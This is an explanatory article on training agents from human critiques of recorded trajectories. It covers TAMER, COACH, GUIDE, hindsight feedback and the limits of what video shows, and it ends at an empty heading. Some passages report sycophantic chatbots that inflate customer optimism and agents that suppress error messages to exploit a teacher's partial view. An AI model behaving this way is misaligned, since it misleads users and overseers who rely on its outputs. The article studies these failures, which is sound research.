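# Learning from human feedback on recorded agent behaviour

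## Recorded trajectories and the forms of human feedback

Learning from human feedback on recorded behaviour is a family of methods for training artificial agents, such as robots, game-playing programs, or language models that use software tools. A computer records the agent attempting a task. A person, called the teacher, then watches the recording and judges what was good or bad, and a training program uses those judgments to change how the agent acts. A judgment on part or all of a recorded attempt is called a critique. Judgments that the teacher gives while the agent is still acting are called live feedback.

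The methods belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. The score is easy to define for a board game, but often not for a robot that tidies a room. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), who reviewed 141 papers for *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, note that defining a valid score for many real problems is as hard as solving them. In such cases, the methods use human judgment instead of a predefined score.

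There are many recordings to judge. By September 2025, more than 2,200 contributors had shared over 16,000 robot datasets in a single open format, according to *LeRobot* (2026), which describes the software library behind that format. But large robot datasets consist mostly of human demonstrations, and failures are harder to find. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) gets them from test runs, collecting 3,718 real-robot episodes from the evaluation of seven control programs on 12 tasks. The operator who ran each episode labelled it. None of the eight comparable benchmarks the paper examined releases labelled test runs.

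### The vocabulary, with a cup

An imaginary robot arm carries a cup for 12 seconds. It acts 10 times a second, for a total of 120 steps, while a camera films it at 30 frames a second, for a total of 360 frames. The arm grips too weakly at 4.0 seconds (step 40), and the cup visibly slips at 8.0 seconds (step 80).

OpenAI's *Part 1*, an introductory text on the key concepts of reinforcement learning, defines a state as a complete description of the world at one moment. In the cup example, the state includes the position and speed of every joint, the cup's position, and the force between gripper and cup. An observation is a partial description of the state, here perhaps a camera image and the joint angles. An action is what the agent does at one step, such as sending a set of motor commands. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A policy may be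 deterministic, or it may assign a probability to each possible action and sample one, which textbooks write as a_t ~ π(· | s_t). OpenAI points out that using s in this formula is a convention, since a real agent has access only to the observation.

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that the agent passes through,

τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …),

and one complete run is an episode. Many authors use *episode* and *rollout* simply as other names for a trajectory. A segment is a contiguous stretch of a trajectory, and a clip is the video of a segment. In the standard model the next state depends only on the present state and action. So whatever the weak grip at step 40 does to the cup at step 80, it does through every state in between, whether or not a camera shows it.

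The reward r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the number that scores a step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory. Often the sum multiplies the reward at step t by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count less. With γ = 0.99, a penalty for the slip at step 40 counts for 0.99⁴⁰, or about two thirds, of its full size. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return. When nobody can write R down, a training program can fit a reward model, a learned function that predicts how a teacher would score behaviour, and use its predictions instead.

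### The log and the recording

An episode's log should be distinguished from its recording. The log is the machine's record of the agent's inputs and actions at each step. The recording is what the teacher sees afterwards, such as a video, replay or transcript.

*Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026), a library for sharing reinforcement learning data, uses a typical log format. Each episode holds observations, actions, rewards and two kinds of end flag, one for when the task itself ended and one for when a time limit cut the run short. The learner must distinguish them because treating a time limit as a true ending biases its estimates of future reward. Logs from a physical robot look like those in *RADAR* (2026), a benchmark for robot policies that take images and instructions as input. Every step has three colour images of 640 × 480 pixels, eight numbers for the robot's state,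 eight for its action, a timestamp, and the frame and episode numbers. The eight "state" numbers describe the robot's own body but not the object in its gripper, so strictly speaking they are another observation.

Files on disk are often split the same way. *BEAVR* (2025), a paper on remote control of two-armed robots, explains that the LeRobot library's format, which *RADAR* also uses, stores observations and actions in tables and video in separate compressed files. Sending a teacher only the video file leaves out the rest of the log. A recording can also contain something the log lacks, such as the view from a camera in the corner of the room whose images the policy never received.

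Unlike an episode recorded on a physical arm, a simulated one can be reproduced exactly. Younis and colleagues store the random seed of each episode, so anyone who reruns the same policy from that seed, with the policy's own randomness also fixed, gets the same episode. A researcher could then film it from a new angle for a teacher who found the first recording confusing. This works only if the software matches, because the same policy can produce a different trajectory in another version of the physics simulator.

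To use a critique, the training program must match a time in the recording to a step in the log. If the two share a clock, the program can calculate the step. The cup episode has three frames per step, so if numbering starts at zero, step 40 covers frames 120 to 122 and step 80 covers frames 240 to 242. The recorder in *Game2Player* (2026), a project that trains game-playing agents, samples the state of the game on the same clock as the video and drops any episode in which those samples cover less than 90% of the run.

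### What the teacher sees and what the learner keeps

In the first case, the teacher sees a video while the learner keeps the full log. *TraCeS* (2025), a method for learning safety limits, used this arrangement in a small experiment with a simulated running robot that had to stay upright for 150 steps. An annotator watched each run without knowing which policy had produced it and marked it as a violation if the robot fell. This produced 100 labelled trajectories for each of three random seeds. The annotator never had to look at a joint angle, yet the learner could relate every label to the logged steps. In the cup example, when the teacher marks the slip on frame 240, the training program can look up step 80 and retrieve a gripper command that the teacher has never seen. The marked frame corresponds exactly to a logged step, but the teacher may have blamed the wrong step, since the video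 may not show how hard the arm was gripping.

In other set-ups the teacher also sees the actions, as is normally the case with a language-model agent's transcript. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) represents such a trajectory as user messages, the agent's actions (file edits, commands and other tool calls) and the observations that come back. It divides this sequence into segments that run from a user's message to the agent's signal that it has finished. *BEDD* (2023), a Minecraft dataset, pairs videos of play with the action executed at each frame, which a replay could display beside the picture. Similarly, a graph of grip force under the cup video would show the weak command four seconds before the slip, though it would help only a teacher who knows how much force a cup needs.

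Some recordings, including most footage on the internet, are videos with no record of the actions taken. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a common way to infer them. The learner first tries things out in the environment and fits an inverse dynamics model, which estimates the action that led from one state to the next. It then applies the model to the video. In the cup example, this would probably fail at the one step that matters, because a weak grip and a firm one can look alike from frame to frame. Critiques of such a video can still train a reward model that scores images, and that model can score later attempts. But the critiques cannot be used to make a particular action more or less likely if that action is unknown.

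Automatic judges also differ in how much of the recording they use. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) note that a reward model may take as input a single image, a stretch of video or a whole run, optionally with actions, joint readings and simulator state.

### Forms of critique

Whatever the teacher does at the screen, the program must turn it into something it can train on. Metz and colleagues write this step as a translation φ from a raw measurement m to a pair,

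φ: m → (T, r),

where T is the target, the piece of behaviour that the judgment concerns, and r is the value that the judgment gives it. The target may be one state and action, a segment, an episode, or the agent's behaviour in general. For a comparison the target has two members, and the value is an order between them. The forms of critique differ mainly in how much of this pair the teacher supplies and how much the program has to work out.

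| Form | On the cup recording | What it tells the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Label on an action | "Bad" on step 40 | This action was wrong in this situation; the neighbouring steps get no verdict. |
| Label on a segment | "Bad" on 7.5 to 8.5 s (steps 75 to 84) | The stretch as a whole was poor, though perhaps not every action in it. |
| Mark at a moment | A tap at 8.0 s | Something important happened near step 80, of unstated length and cause. |
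| Curve over time | A line that stays high and drops at 8.0 s | How the teacher's opinion rises and falls along the episode, with a value for each step. |
| Comparison of two clips | Another run's clip preferred to this one | Which clip is better; both may be bad, and the size of the gap stays unknown. |
| Written comment | "It should have held the cup more firmly from the start" | Possibly the cause and the remedy, once a program has worked out which steps and what value the words imply. |

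An episode label is a segment label that covers the whole episode, and it can have more than two values. In *Rollout then Recycle*, operators labelled each run a success, a failure or "suboptimal", which meant that it reached the goal with a poor finish. A run in which an arm delivers a cup after nearly dropping it would presumably be labelled suboptimal, whereas a two-way label would count it as a success.

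Labelling specific moments in a run can recover some of the information lost when the whole episode gets a single label. *Event2Reward* (2026) starts from about 100,000 raw robot runs. It marks when events such as stalls, lost progress and recoveries occur, then uses them to judge which of two moments in a run is further along. The rationale is that a failed run may still have made progress, so the label "failure" alone does not show that anything went backwards. People annotate the retained runs without seeing a language model's labels, and training uses only comparisons that the images visibly support. This last rule excludes guesswork, but it would also exclude the weak grip at step 40 if the video does not show it.

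Comments carry the most information and need the most interpretation. Metz and colleagues give a sentiment classifier as a simple way to translate a comment into −1, 0 or +1. Applied to the comment in the table, it would presumably return −1 and lose both the advice and the hint about when the trouble began. Even a button press leaves some ambiguity. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) notes that feedback always comes after the action it concerns and may refer to one state or to a whole sequence.

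When teachers choose which steps to mark, an unmarked step is also ambiguous, because the teacher may have approved of it or not noticed it. If the program instead picks a segment and asks for a verdict, a missing answer is simply missing data. Metz and colleagues therefore separate requested feedback from volunteered feedback, since the program does not control which behaviour the volunteered feedback covers.

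Other authors use the word *critique* more narrowly. *RLHF-Blender* (2023), a configurable interface for collecting feedback, distinguishes five types: evaluative, comparative, corrective, demonstrative and descriptive. In the broad sense, critique includes evaluation, comparison and comments that describe what was wrong.

### Demonstration, intervention and imitation from video

In a demonstration, the teacher performs the task. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) formally distinguishes demonstrations, which do not depend on any particular trajectory of the agent, from corrections, which start from a trajectory the teacher has seen and change it into a better one. A correction is therefore similar to a critique. For example, a teacher who enters a higher grip force for step 40 both criticizes the recorded action and supplies a replacement. If the teacher only labels the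 action "bad", the agent has to find a better one itself, but the teacher has less to do and need not be able to perform the task. Zhang and colleagues compare this teacher to a sports coach, whose comments help athletes far more skilled than the coach.

Live intervention changes the episode while it is happening. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), an earlier survey, describes a supervisor who blocks catastrophic actions during training, and the blocked actions become strong negative examples. On robots, the supervisor may take over the controls. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two people look after twelve robots at once. One watches the floor, calls for takeovers and resets the scenes, and the other remotely steers robots out of trouble. Had such an operator taken over the arm at 8.0 seconds, the cup might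 have been safe, and the log from step 80 on would contain a person's actions, whereas a critique leaves the logged actions unchanged. After the runs in *HELP*, a trained model divides the robots' unassisted behaviour into stretches of progress, idling, failure and recovery, and the next round of training uses the useful stretches along with the human takeovers.

Imitation from video also begins with a recording, but the learner is the one who watches it. For example, a robot watches a video of a person carrying a cup properly and tries to reproduce the sequence of states without access to the person's actions. The video gives the robot an example to copy but no human judgment of its own behaviour.

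## How judging a recording differs from judging a live agent

Someone judging a video of the cup-carrying arm can watch it to the end and go back, while someone judging the arm live has to react to the slip at 8.0 seconds as the arm keeps moving, without knowing whether the cup will fall. The two best-known methods for live feedback are based on conflicting assumptions about what a teacher means by "good", and the same conflict arises with critiques of recordings.

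### TAMER and COACH

TAMER, a framework that Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, treats a button press as a label on the agent's most recent actions. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, give two reasons for this. A teacher who judges an action has already considered its long-term effects, so the judgment is complete in itself. And it comes late only by the time the teacher needs to form and express it, a delay that TAMER can model. The program therefore assumes that the teacher has an internal function H(s, a), which scores every action a in every state s. It fits an estimate Ĥ to the button presses, and the agent picks the action with the highest estimated score:

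a = argmax Ĥ(s, a).

An ordinary reinforcement learner would instead add up the praise it expects over the rest of the episode. If a teacher praises a robot for approaching a goal, for example, the robot may learn to back away and approach again to get more praise.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, proposed a different interpretation. Their method, COACH, treats feedback as a comparison with what the agent usually does. The mathematical name for this comparison is the advantage,

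A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s),

where Q^π is the return to expect if the agent takes action a now and then follows its present policy π, and V^π is the return to expect if it follows π from the start. The program never calculates either. It uses the teacher's feedback f as an estimate of the difference and adjusts the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s),

where α sets the size of the adjustment. Praise makes the action more likely in that state, and blame makes it less likely.

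Suppose a weak, a medium and a firm grip on the cup are worth 1, 2 and 3 points. While the arm nearly always uses the weak grip, the medium grip has an advantage of about +1 and deserves praise, but this advantage drops to about −1 once the arm nearly always uses the firm grip. The firm grip's advantage also falls, to about zero, so the teacher can stop praising it. TAMER cannot represent this pattern because H gives the medium grip one fixed score.

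MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this difference with a wheeled robot. The trainer gave it many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When the robot saw both objects, it stayed still, as intended. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and under TAMER it then drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier burst, so it lowered the estimated score for staying still below the score for driving forward. Under COACH, any reward for staying still would have strengthened that behaviour. The researchers designed the demonstration to expose this problem, and one of them was the trainer.

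### Feedback that depends on the agent's habits

MacGlashan and colleagues found evidence that ordinary people judge an agent's behaviour relative to its habits. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a needlessly long way round them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the participant rated the dog on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

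The researchers scripted the dog to behave as described for two episodes and always take the alright route in the third. All participants therefore judged the same first step of that last episode, and only their earlier experience of the dog differed. The step's average rating was 9.8 among participants who were used to a bad dog, −18.3 among those used to an alright dog and −10.8 among those used to a good one.

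If feedback depended only on the state and the action, we would not expect this change of sign. But the numbers do not fit the advantage formula very well either. An action that the agent always takes has an advantage of zero, but people who saw an alright dog stay alright gave it the lowest average feedback of the three groups, although the difference from the good-dog group was not significant. Perhaps they were annoyed that two episodes of feedback had changed nothing. So the study is better evidence that feedback depends on the policy than that it equals the advantage. The evidence also comes from one step in one small grid, and the paper does not say how many people took part.

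If people judge an agent relative to what they expect of it, the order in which they see recordings probably matters. A teacher watching live sees the agent's habits form, but one who receives clips from early and late policies in random order may not know what the agent usually does and may compare each clip with the previous one. Telling teachers which standard to use might help, though the dog study did not test this. A critique made relative to an old policy can also become outdated once the agent has improved.

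### Pausing, speed, and the teacher's time

The robot that MacGlashan and colleagues trained chose an action every 33 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge each action live. With a recording, the teacher can slow the video down or stop at a single frame. Live training can sometimes be paused too, and this robot's trainer had a button for that, but returning a live agent to an earlier moment requires a simulator.

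Burn, Crabbe and Hwa (2021), in *Let's Do the Time Warp Again*, built a system that let people rewind an agent as it learned Frogger, an arade game in which a frog crosses a road and a river. Each of 49 college students watched an agent learn and could freeze it, step back through up to 50 states, and take control from there. When a student took control, the system also restored the agent's parameters to their earlier values. The students helped for up to ten minutes, and the agents then continued training alone. These agents reached an average reward of about 41, compared with 26 for agents without a teacher and 42 to 45 for agents taught by programs that had already learned the game.

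This combines live teaching with rewinding, but it gives little evidence of how much the rewinding helped, because every student could rewind. The students also supplied actions instead of judgments. Speed remained a problem once they took over, because the game kept running at its own pace and the program counted each moment without a key press as a decision to stand still.

Recordings make it easier to use several teachers. Ten people can judge the same video independently, and a researcher can see where they disagree. A live agent can also learn from several people. MacGlashan and colleagues mention one that learned from many users in an online chat room. But if each teacher trains a separate copy of an agent, the copies soon behave differently, and the teachers no longer judge the same behaviour.

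None of these studies compared how much time it takes to judge the same behaviour live and from a recording. A minute of live behaviour takes at least a minute of the teacher's time, plus any waiting while someone resets the scene. A recording leaves out the resets, and the teacher can skip the dull parts. But rewinding can make reviewing slower. A teacher who watches the 12-second cup video once at normal speed and again at half speed spends 36 seconds on it, three times as long as the live teacher. Recordings also make it unnecessary for the teacher and the robot to be available at the same time.

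### Steering, and the case for live feedback

A live teacher can prompt the behaviour they want to reward, but someone judging a recording cannot change what the agent does. In one of their robot tests, MacGlashan and colleagues used a technique from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow a ball, then used the ball to lead it to a cylinder and rewarded the whole approach. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball. A recording of the untrained robot might not have shown any approach to the cylinder for a viewer to reward.

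Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) argue in *GUIDE* that comparing recorded episodes requires a large number of them, which makes this approach unsuitable for guiding an agent in real time. In their method, the teacher rates the agent continuously as it plays by hovering a mouse over a scale from −1 to 1. The program shifts the ratings back by a fixed delay and adds them to any reward from the game. It also trains a model to imitate the ratings, so that training can continue after the teacher leaves.

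The researchers tested GUIDE with 50 people who had no training in the task or the algorithm. With ten minutes of feedback, agents in two maze games achieved success rates up to 30% higher than the same learning algorithm without human feedback, and needed about half the training time to reach that algorithm's level. In a simpler bowling game the gain was slight. Two minutes of feedback made the agents explore one of the mazes faster. These are good results for live feedback, but the comparison was with no human feedback and with another live method, so we don't know whether ten minutes spent reviewing recordings would have done as well. The argument about needing a stock of episodes is also weaker for a laboratory that already has thousands recorded.

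For robots, Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, make a case based on convenience. Marking a trajectory afterwards requires an interface that displays it and lets the teacher place the marks, while live marking requires only a button. Their program labels every step good by default. When the robot goes wrong, the teacher presses the button to switch the label to zero, and presses again when the behaviour is acceptable. The teacher can also take over and correct the movement. The training loss for each step is

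L(s, a) = −q · log π(a | s),

where q is the label. With q = 0 the step has no effect, so the robot imitates its own good actions and ignores the bad ones. Chisari and colleagues add that a live teacher sees the policy improve and can tell when to stop.

In simulated tests with 12 users, Chisari and colleagues trained robots that had all started with 10 demonstrations. With the demonstrations alone, the robots succeeded in 25% of attempts at pushing a button and 20% at unplugging a charger. Training with good and bad labels raised these rates to only 41% and 32%, but when the teachers could also correct the robot, they rose to 94% and 90%. Chisari and colleagues attribute the weak result from labels alone partly to small timing errors, which let bad actions into the training data. A teacher with a recording could have moved a badly placed label, although labels of any kind would still not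 have shown the robot a better movement.

A live agent can also influence its teacher. In one experiment, Knox and colleagues programmed some game-playing agents to choose worse moves when their teacher gave feedback less often. Among people who trained their agents successfully, these agents seemed to receive more feedback than agents that always chose their highest-rated move, but the groups had only 10 and 16 people and the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Across all participants, the agents that always chose their highest-rated move learned to play better. A recording shows the same behaviour however attentive the viewer is.

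### What people do when they think it is a recording

In another experiment from the same paper, Knox and colleagues tested whether people give different feedback when they believe they are watching a recording. Undergraduates watched a TAMER agent play Tetris. The researchers told 27 of them that the agent was learning from their feedback, and told the other 30 to critique a recording of a learning agent. In fact, both groups were training an agent. All participants pressed one key for good moves and another for bad, and could press repeatedly to make a judgment stronger, up to 4 points either way. Each judgment applied to where the agent had put the previous piece, so participants had plenty of time to respond.

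Most of the researchers expected that people who knew they were teaching would stop giving feedback once the agent played reasonably well, which might leave it worse trained. Another prediction was that teachers would pay more attention than critics and so train better agents. To test these predictions, the researchers counted the feedback in each block of 80 moves, up to move 720. After each block, they also saved a copy of the agent, had it play 20 games without further training, and counted the rows it cleared.

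They found no significant difference in how often the two groups gave feedback or in how well their agents played. A non-significant result can mean that a study was too small, so they also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The data on feedback frequency were 4.67 times as likely under "no difference" as under the alternative. For performance at the end of training, the factor was 4.28. Researchers commonly regard a factor above 3 as substantial evidence, though the factor depends on how large a difference the alternative hypothesis assumes.

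This is good evidence that what people believe about their role has little effect by itself, at least in Tetris. But the experiment changed only that belief and did not give the critics the benefits of a recording. They judged each move in real time, apparently with no way to pause or rewind, and did not know how the game would end. Their feedback also changed the agent's later moves, although they did not know it.

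The instructions may also have hidden a difference in how often the two groups gave feedback. Knox and colleagues told participants to press a key if the agent had made a good or bad move, and both groups pressed very often. In their next experiment, they asked participants to give feedback only when they felt it was necessary, expecting this to make differences between groups easier to see. They did not repeat the comparison between teaching and critiquing with the new instructions.

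### Turning stored live feedback into comparisons

Live feedback can become recorded data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) extended COACH by saving each judgment with the stretch of behaviour that led up to it. The agent could then learn from the same judgment many times, with a correction for how far its policy had since changed. It learned tasks in Minecraft from the raw image with 10 to 15 minutes of feedback. The agent always took its most probable action, because a random mixture of actions would have been hard for the teacher to follow.

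*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) re-examined the ratings from the 50 GUIDE participants and found that the same person often gave very different ratings to moments when the agent was doing nearly the same thing. Ji and Chen think that teachers raise their standards during training, rewarding an agent for exploring at first and later expecting it to head for the goal. That would agree with the dog study. However, they matched moments by how similar the images looked, and lapses of attention could also make the ratings vary, so the evidence for inconsistency is stronger than the evidence for a steady rise in standards.

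Their remedy is to compare ratings only when they are close together in time, on the assumption that a person's standard stays about the same for 5 seconds. Each 5-second window contains 10 ratings, and the program compares every pair, which gives

10 × 9 / 2 = 45 comparisons.

If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the program records a tie. Otherwise it records the higher-rated behaviour as preferred. A live teacher of the cup robot might rate one moment at 0.6 and a later one, just after the slip, at −0.4. The program would record that the earlier behaviour was better and discard the numbers. The program then trains a reward model on these comparisons and uses it to continue training the agent without the teacher.

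Comparing nearby ratings produced better agents than GUIDE in all three games when the ratings came from the 15 participants who had scored highest on a set of cognitive tests. With all 50 participants, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure, one of the maze games. The method corrects for slow changes in a rater's standard, but not for careless ratings.

To deal with careless teachers, Ji and Chen combined the participants' judgments. Each participant had trained a different agent, so the 50 people had never rated the same episode. The program trained one reward model per person and had all 50 models vote on pairs of clips. The share of votes became the new label, which preserved the degree of disagreement. In all three games, voting gave better results than the other methods that learned from human feedback, whether the participants were the top 15 or all 50. In both maze games,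 it also beat a reward that experts had designed by hand. Putting everyone's comparisons into one dataset worked less well there.

With recordings, a researcher could show the same clips to all 50 people and count their actual votes. The participants could also compare clips from different runs, whereas *Pref-GUIDE* only compares moments a few seconds apart, within a window. But Ji and Chen needed no extra time from the participants.

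### Hindsight and outcome bias

TAMER assumes that a teacher already takes long-term effects into account. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested what happens when that forecast is wrong, using language models that give shopping advice. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution, for instance, and cannot see which models have it, so the customer has to ask the chatbot. A rating given straight after the conversation depends on what the customer now believes:

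immediate rating ≈ E[U(s)], with s drawn from the customer's beliefs,

where s is the true state of the products and U is how well the purchase turns out. A chatbot can raise this rating by giving good advice or by making the customer too optimistic. A rating given after the customer learns what the television can do removes most of the reward for false optimism.

The researchers trained one chatbot on immediate judgments and another on judgments made after a simulated outcome. During training, a large language model played both the customer and the judge. The researchers then recruited 200 people to test the chatbots. Each person chatted, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

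| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained on hindsight judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Objective value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The objective value was −1 for a product that lacked the required feature and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots about equally, although one gave much worse advice, and only the second rating revealed the difference. A teacher who reviews recordings therefore has reason to watch the whole episode before judging its beginning. In the cup video, nothing looks wrong at 4.0 seconds, and the teacher has reason to go back and examine the grip only after seeing the slip.

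The opposite worry is that people who know how a decision turned out will judge it by its result rather than by whether it was sound when it was made. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Liang and colleagues' experiment can't show how serious this bias is, because luck played almost no part in their outcomes. If the chatbot said a television had 8K resolution and it didn't, the claim was already false when the chatbot made it, and the outcome only revealed the mistake.

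It would be different if chance decided whether the cup spilled. Suppose the arm can use a quiet route, where a passer-by knocks the cup in 10% of runs, or a busy route, where this happens in 30%. The quiet route is the better choice, but a teacher who judges by the outcome will call it bad one time in ten. If the teacher reviews every run, these errors should average out, since the busy route gets bad labels three times as often.

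Errors from judging a choice by its outcome may not average out if the teacher reviews only the failures to save time. Suppose an agent carrying a cup takes a quiet route in 900 of 1,000 runs and a busy route in the other 100. If it spills the cup about 90 times on the quiet route and about 30 times on the busy one, a program that counts only the bad labels would conclude that the quiet route is worse, even though its spill rate is about 10% rather than 30%. Including the successful runs would correct this, as would asking the teacher to judge the choice of route separately from the spill.

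A review tool could also measure how knowing the outcome affects ratings by stopping the video before the ending, asking for a rating, then showing the rest and asking again. Liang and colleagues' participants rated both before and after seeing the ending. To tell outcome bias from a useful correction, though, the researcher would need cases in which the same sound decision sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails by chance.

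## What a video hides from the teacher

A teacher who rewatches the cup video to find out why the cup slipped will not see the weak grip, because the camera did not capture it. Labels made without such information can all be wrong in the same direction.

### The partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe the teacher's partial view with a function O, which turns each state into what the teacher observes. Applied to every moment of a trajectory τ, it gives the recording o = O(τ). Two different trajectories can give the same recording:

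O(τ_firm) = O(τ_weak), although τ_firm ≠ τ_weak.

For example, the first seven seconds of a run with a firm grip may match those of a run with a weak grip frame for frame. The teacher fills the gap with a belief B(τ | o), which gives a probability to each trajectory that could have produced the recording. Lang and colleagues assume that the teacher then judges the recording by its average return under this belief,

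perceived return = Σ B(τ | o) · G(τ),

where G(τ) is the true return and the sum runs over all trajectories. Suppose that holding on to the cup is worth +1 with a firm grip and −1 with a weak one, and the teacher correctly believes that 20% of grips are weak. The perceived return is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 in both cases. A training program that assumes the teacher saw everything will conclude that holding on is worth 0.6 whatever the grip.

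Even a program given the teacher's belief could not always recover the true values. If holding on were worth 0.5 with a firm grip and 1 with a weak one, the teacher would again perceive a return of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, although the weak grip would now be the better case. Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of ambiguity can remain even with unlimited comparisons.

Lang and colleagues work through two examples in which an agent installs software and the teacher reads a log file. In one, the requirement that the return be a sum of rewards for individual states rules out every wrong candidate. In the other, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the feedback cannot distinguish the two cases, and an agent can learn to exploit this. They acknowledge that their model of the teacher is idealized, since people do not form beliefs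 about every detail of a complex environment.

### Bias and random error

Suppose the teacher sees clips of the cup that end at 7.0 seconds, before anything slips, and rates the action "keep holding" in each one. This action is right when the grip is firm, but in 20% of runs the grip is weak and the arm should tighten it instead. The clips all look alike, so the teacher labels every one "good".

Compare a second teacher, who knows how firm each grip is but presses the wrong key 20% of the time. Over 1,000 runs, their labels would look roughly like this:

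| Teacher | 800 runs with a firm grip | 200 runs with a weak grip | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the grip | 800 good | 200 good | 200 |
| Knows the grip, but finger slips | 640 good, 160 bad | 40 good, 160 bad | 200 |

Both teachers are right 80% of the time, but only the second one's errors average out. If the program takes the majority of nine labels from weak-grip runs, the result will be wrong about 2% of the time with the second teacher and every time with the first. After 100,000 runs, the first teacher will have produced 20,000 wrong labels, all for weak grips.

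Adding more teachers would not help. Ten people who watch the same clips will probably all say "good", and a researcher who checks their agreement will find it excellent. Recording grip force in the log is not enough either. The program can then tell the two states apart, but the teachers have praised holding on in both.

### Force, contact and blocked views

Force is hard to judge by sight, even for experts. In *Novel force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery*, surgeons who could feel the force at their instruments applied 1.96 newtons on average, compared with 2.53 for surgeons who could not. The surgeons without this feedback were still controlling the robot, so someone who only watches a recording presumably knows no more about the force than they did.

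Sometimes, though, movement reveals force. In *Unveiling the invisible*, an experiment from 2024, people took an object from someone who had just lifted it without knowing its weight. The receivers adjusted their first grip to the weight, apparently because they had watched the lift. Practised movement may reveal less, since skilled lifts tend to take about the same time whatever the object weighs, according to *Observation of Both Skilled and Erroneous Object Lifting* (2019). Force can also show in its effect on the object. According to the review *Visual cues of soft-tissue behaviour in minimal-invasive and robotic surgery* (2024), too much force was among the most frequent errors that researchers identified in 50 videos of keyhole surgery. A teacher might likewise notice a hard squeeze on a paper cup, but not on a steel one.

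Objects and the robot's own arm can also block the camera. For the benchmark that accompanies their survey of robot reward models, Liang and colleagues collected 1,117 videos of real robots from up to three cameras per run. Annotators marked whether each camera view showed enough to judge the task. More than a third of the views did not, though most of these showed part of the evidence. Learned policies produced all the runs, and the researchers did not stage the obstructions.

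### Actions and their effects

A robot's movements can look right even when they achieve nothing. In the benchmark, some robots wipe a table with an empty gripper or press a switch that does not flip. Liang and colleagues scored each run in two ways, by adding up the actions the robot had completed and by recording which of the task's conditions held. The final scores differed in over a third of the runs. A teacher who judges by the movements can therefore reach a different verdict from one who checks the result.

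Different commands can also produce the same visible effect. The cup stays in place for several seconds under either grip, so a teacher cannot tell from the effect which command the arm received.

People also disagree about what they see a robot doing. In *Automatic Labelling for Bimanual Mobile Manipulation* (2026), three reviewers checked machine-made annotations of two-armed robots. All three accepted 73.5% of the divisions between stretches of behaviour, but only 56.7% of the labels for what the arms were doing. Poor labels might explain some of this gap, but all three rejected only 4.4% of the arm labels and disagreed about the other 38.9%. Folding clothes was especially difficult, because the hands stay in contact with the cloth and make small adjustments that fit several descriptions.

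### Events between frames

The cup video has three frames for every action, but a video of a faster robot can have fewer frames than actions. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) trains a simulated four-legged robot whose policy chooses 50 actions a second, while its joint controllers run 400 times a second. In a video at 30 frames a second, at least 20 of every 50 actions would have no frame of their own. Even the cup video can miss short contacts, since a 10-millisecond knock fits between two frames 33 milliseconds apart.

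Sampling frames from a video widens the gaps. Liang and colleagues test automatic evaluators on changes from one second to the next, and the cup arm would take 10 steps in that time. If the arm lost its grip and recovered within that second, the two images might look the same.

### The action the agent did not take

Even a recording that hid nothing would show only the action the agent took. A teacher who calls the grip at step 40 "bad" is comparing it with a firmer grip that exists only in the teacher's imagination. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, use a measure of this comparison called regret:

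regret = Σ [V\*(s_t) − Q\*(s_t, a_t)].

Here V\* is the return from acting as well as possible from state s_t, and Q\* is the return from taking the recorded action first and acting as well as possible afterwards. Both depend on possible futures that the video does not show. In one example, a vehicle in a simple grid game collects more points during the clip than one that makes better decisions. A teacher who adds up the visible points will prefer the first vehicle, but a teacher who knows what else each could have done will prefer the second.

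A simulator can sometimes show what a different action would have led to, by returning to the state before the original action and trying another. With a physical arm, the teacher has to rely on experience or on recordings of other runs that started in a similar way.

### What the teacher can still judge

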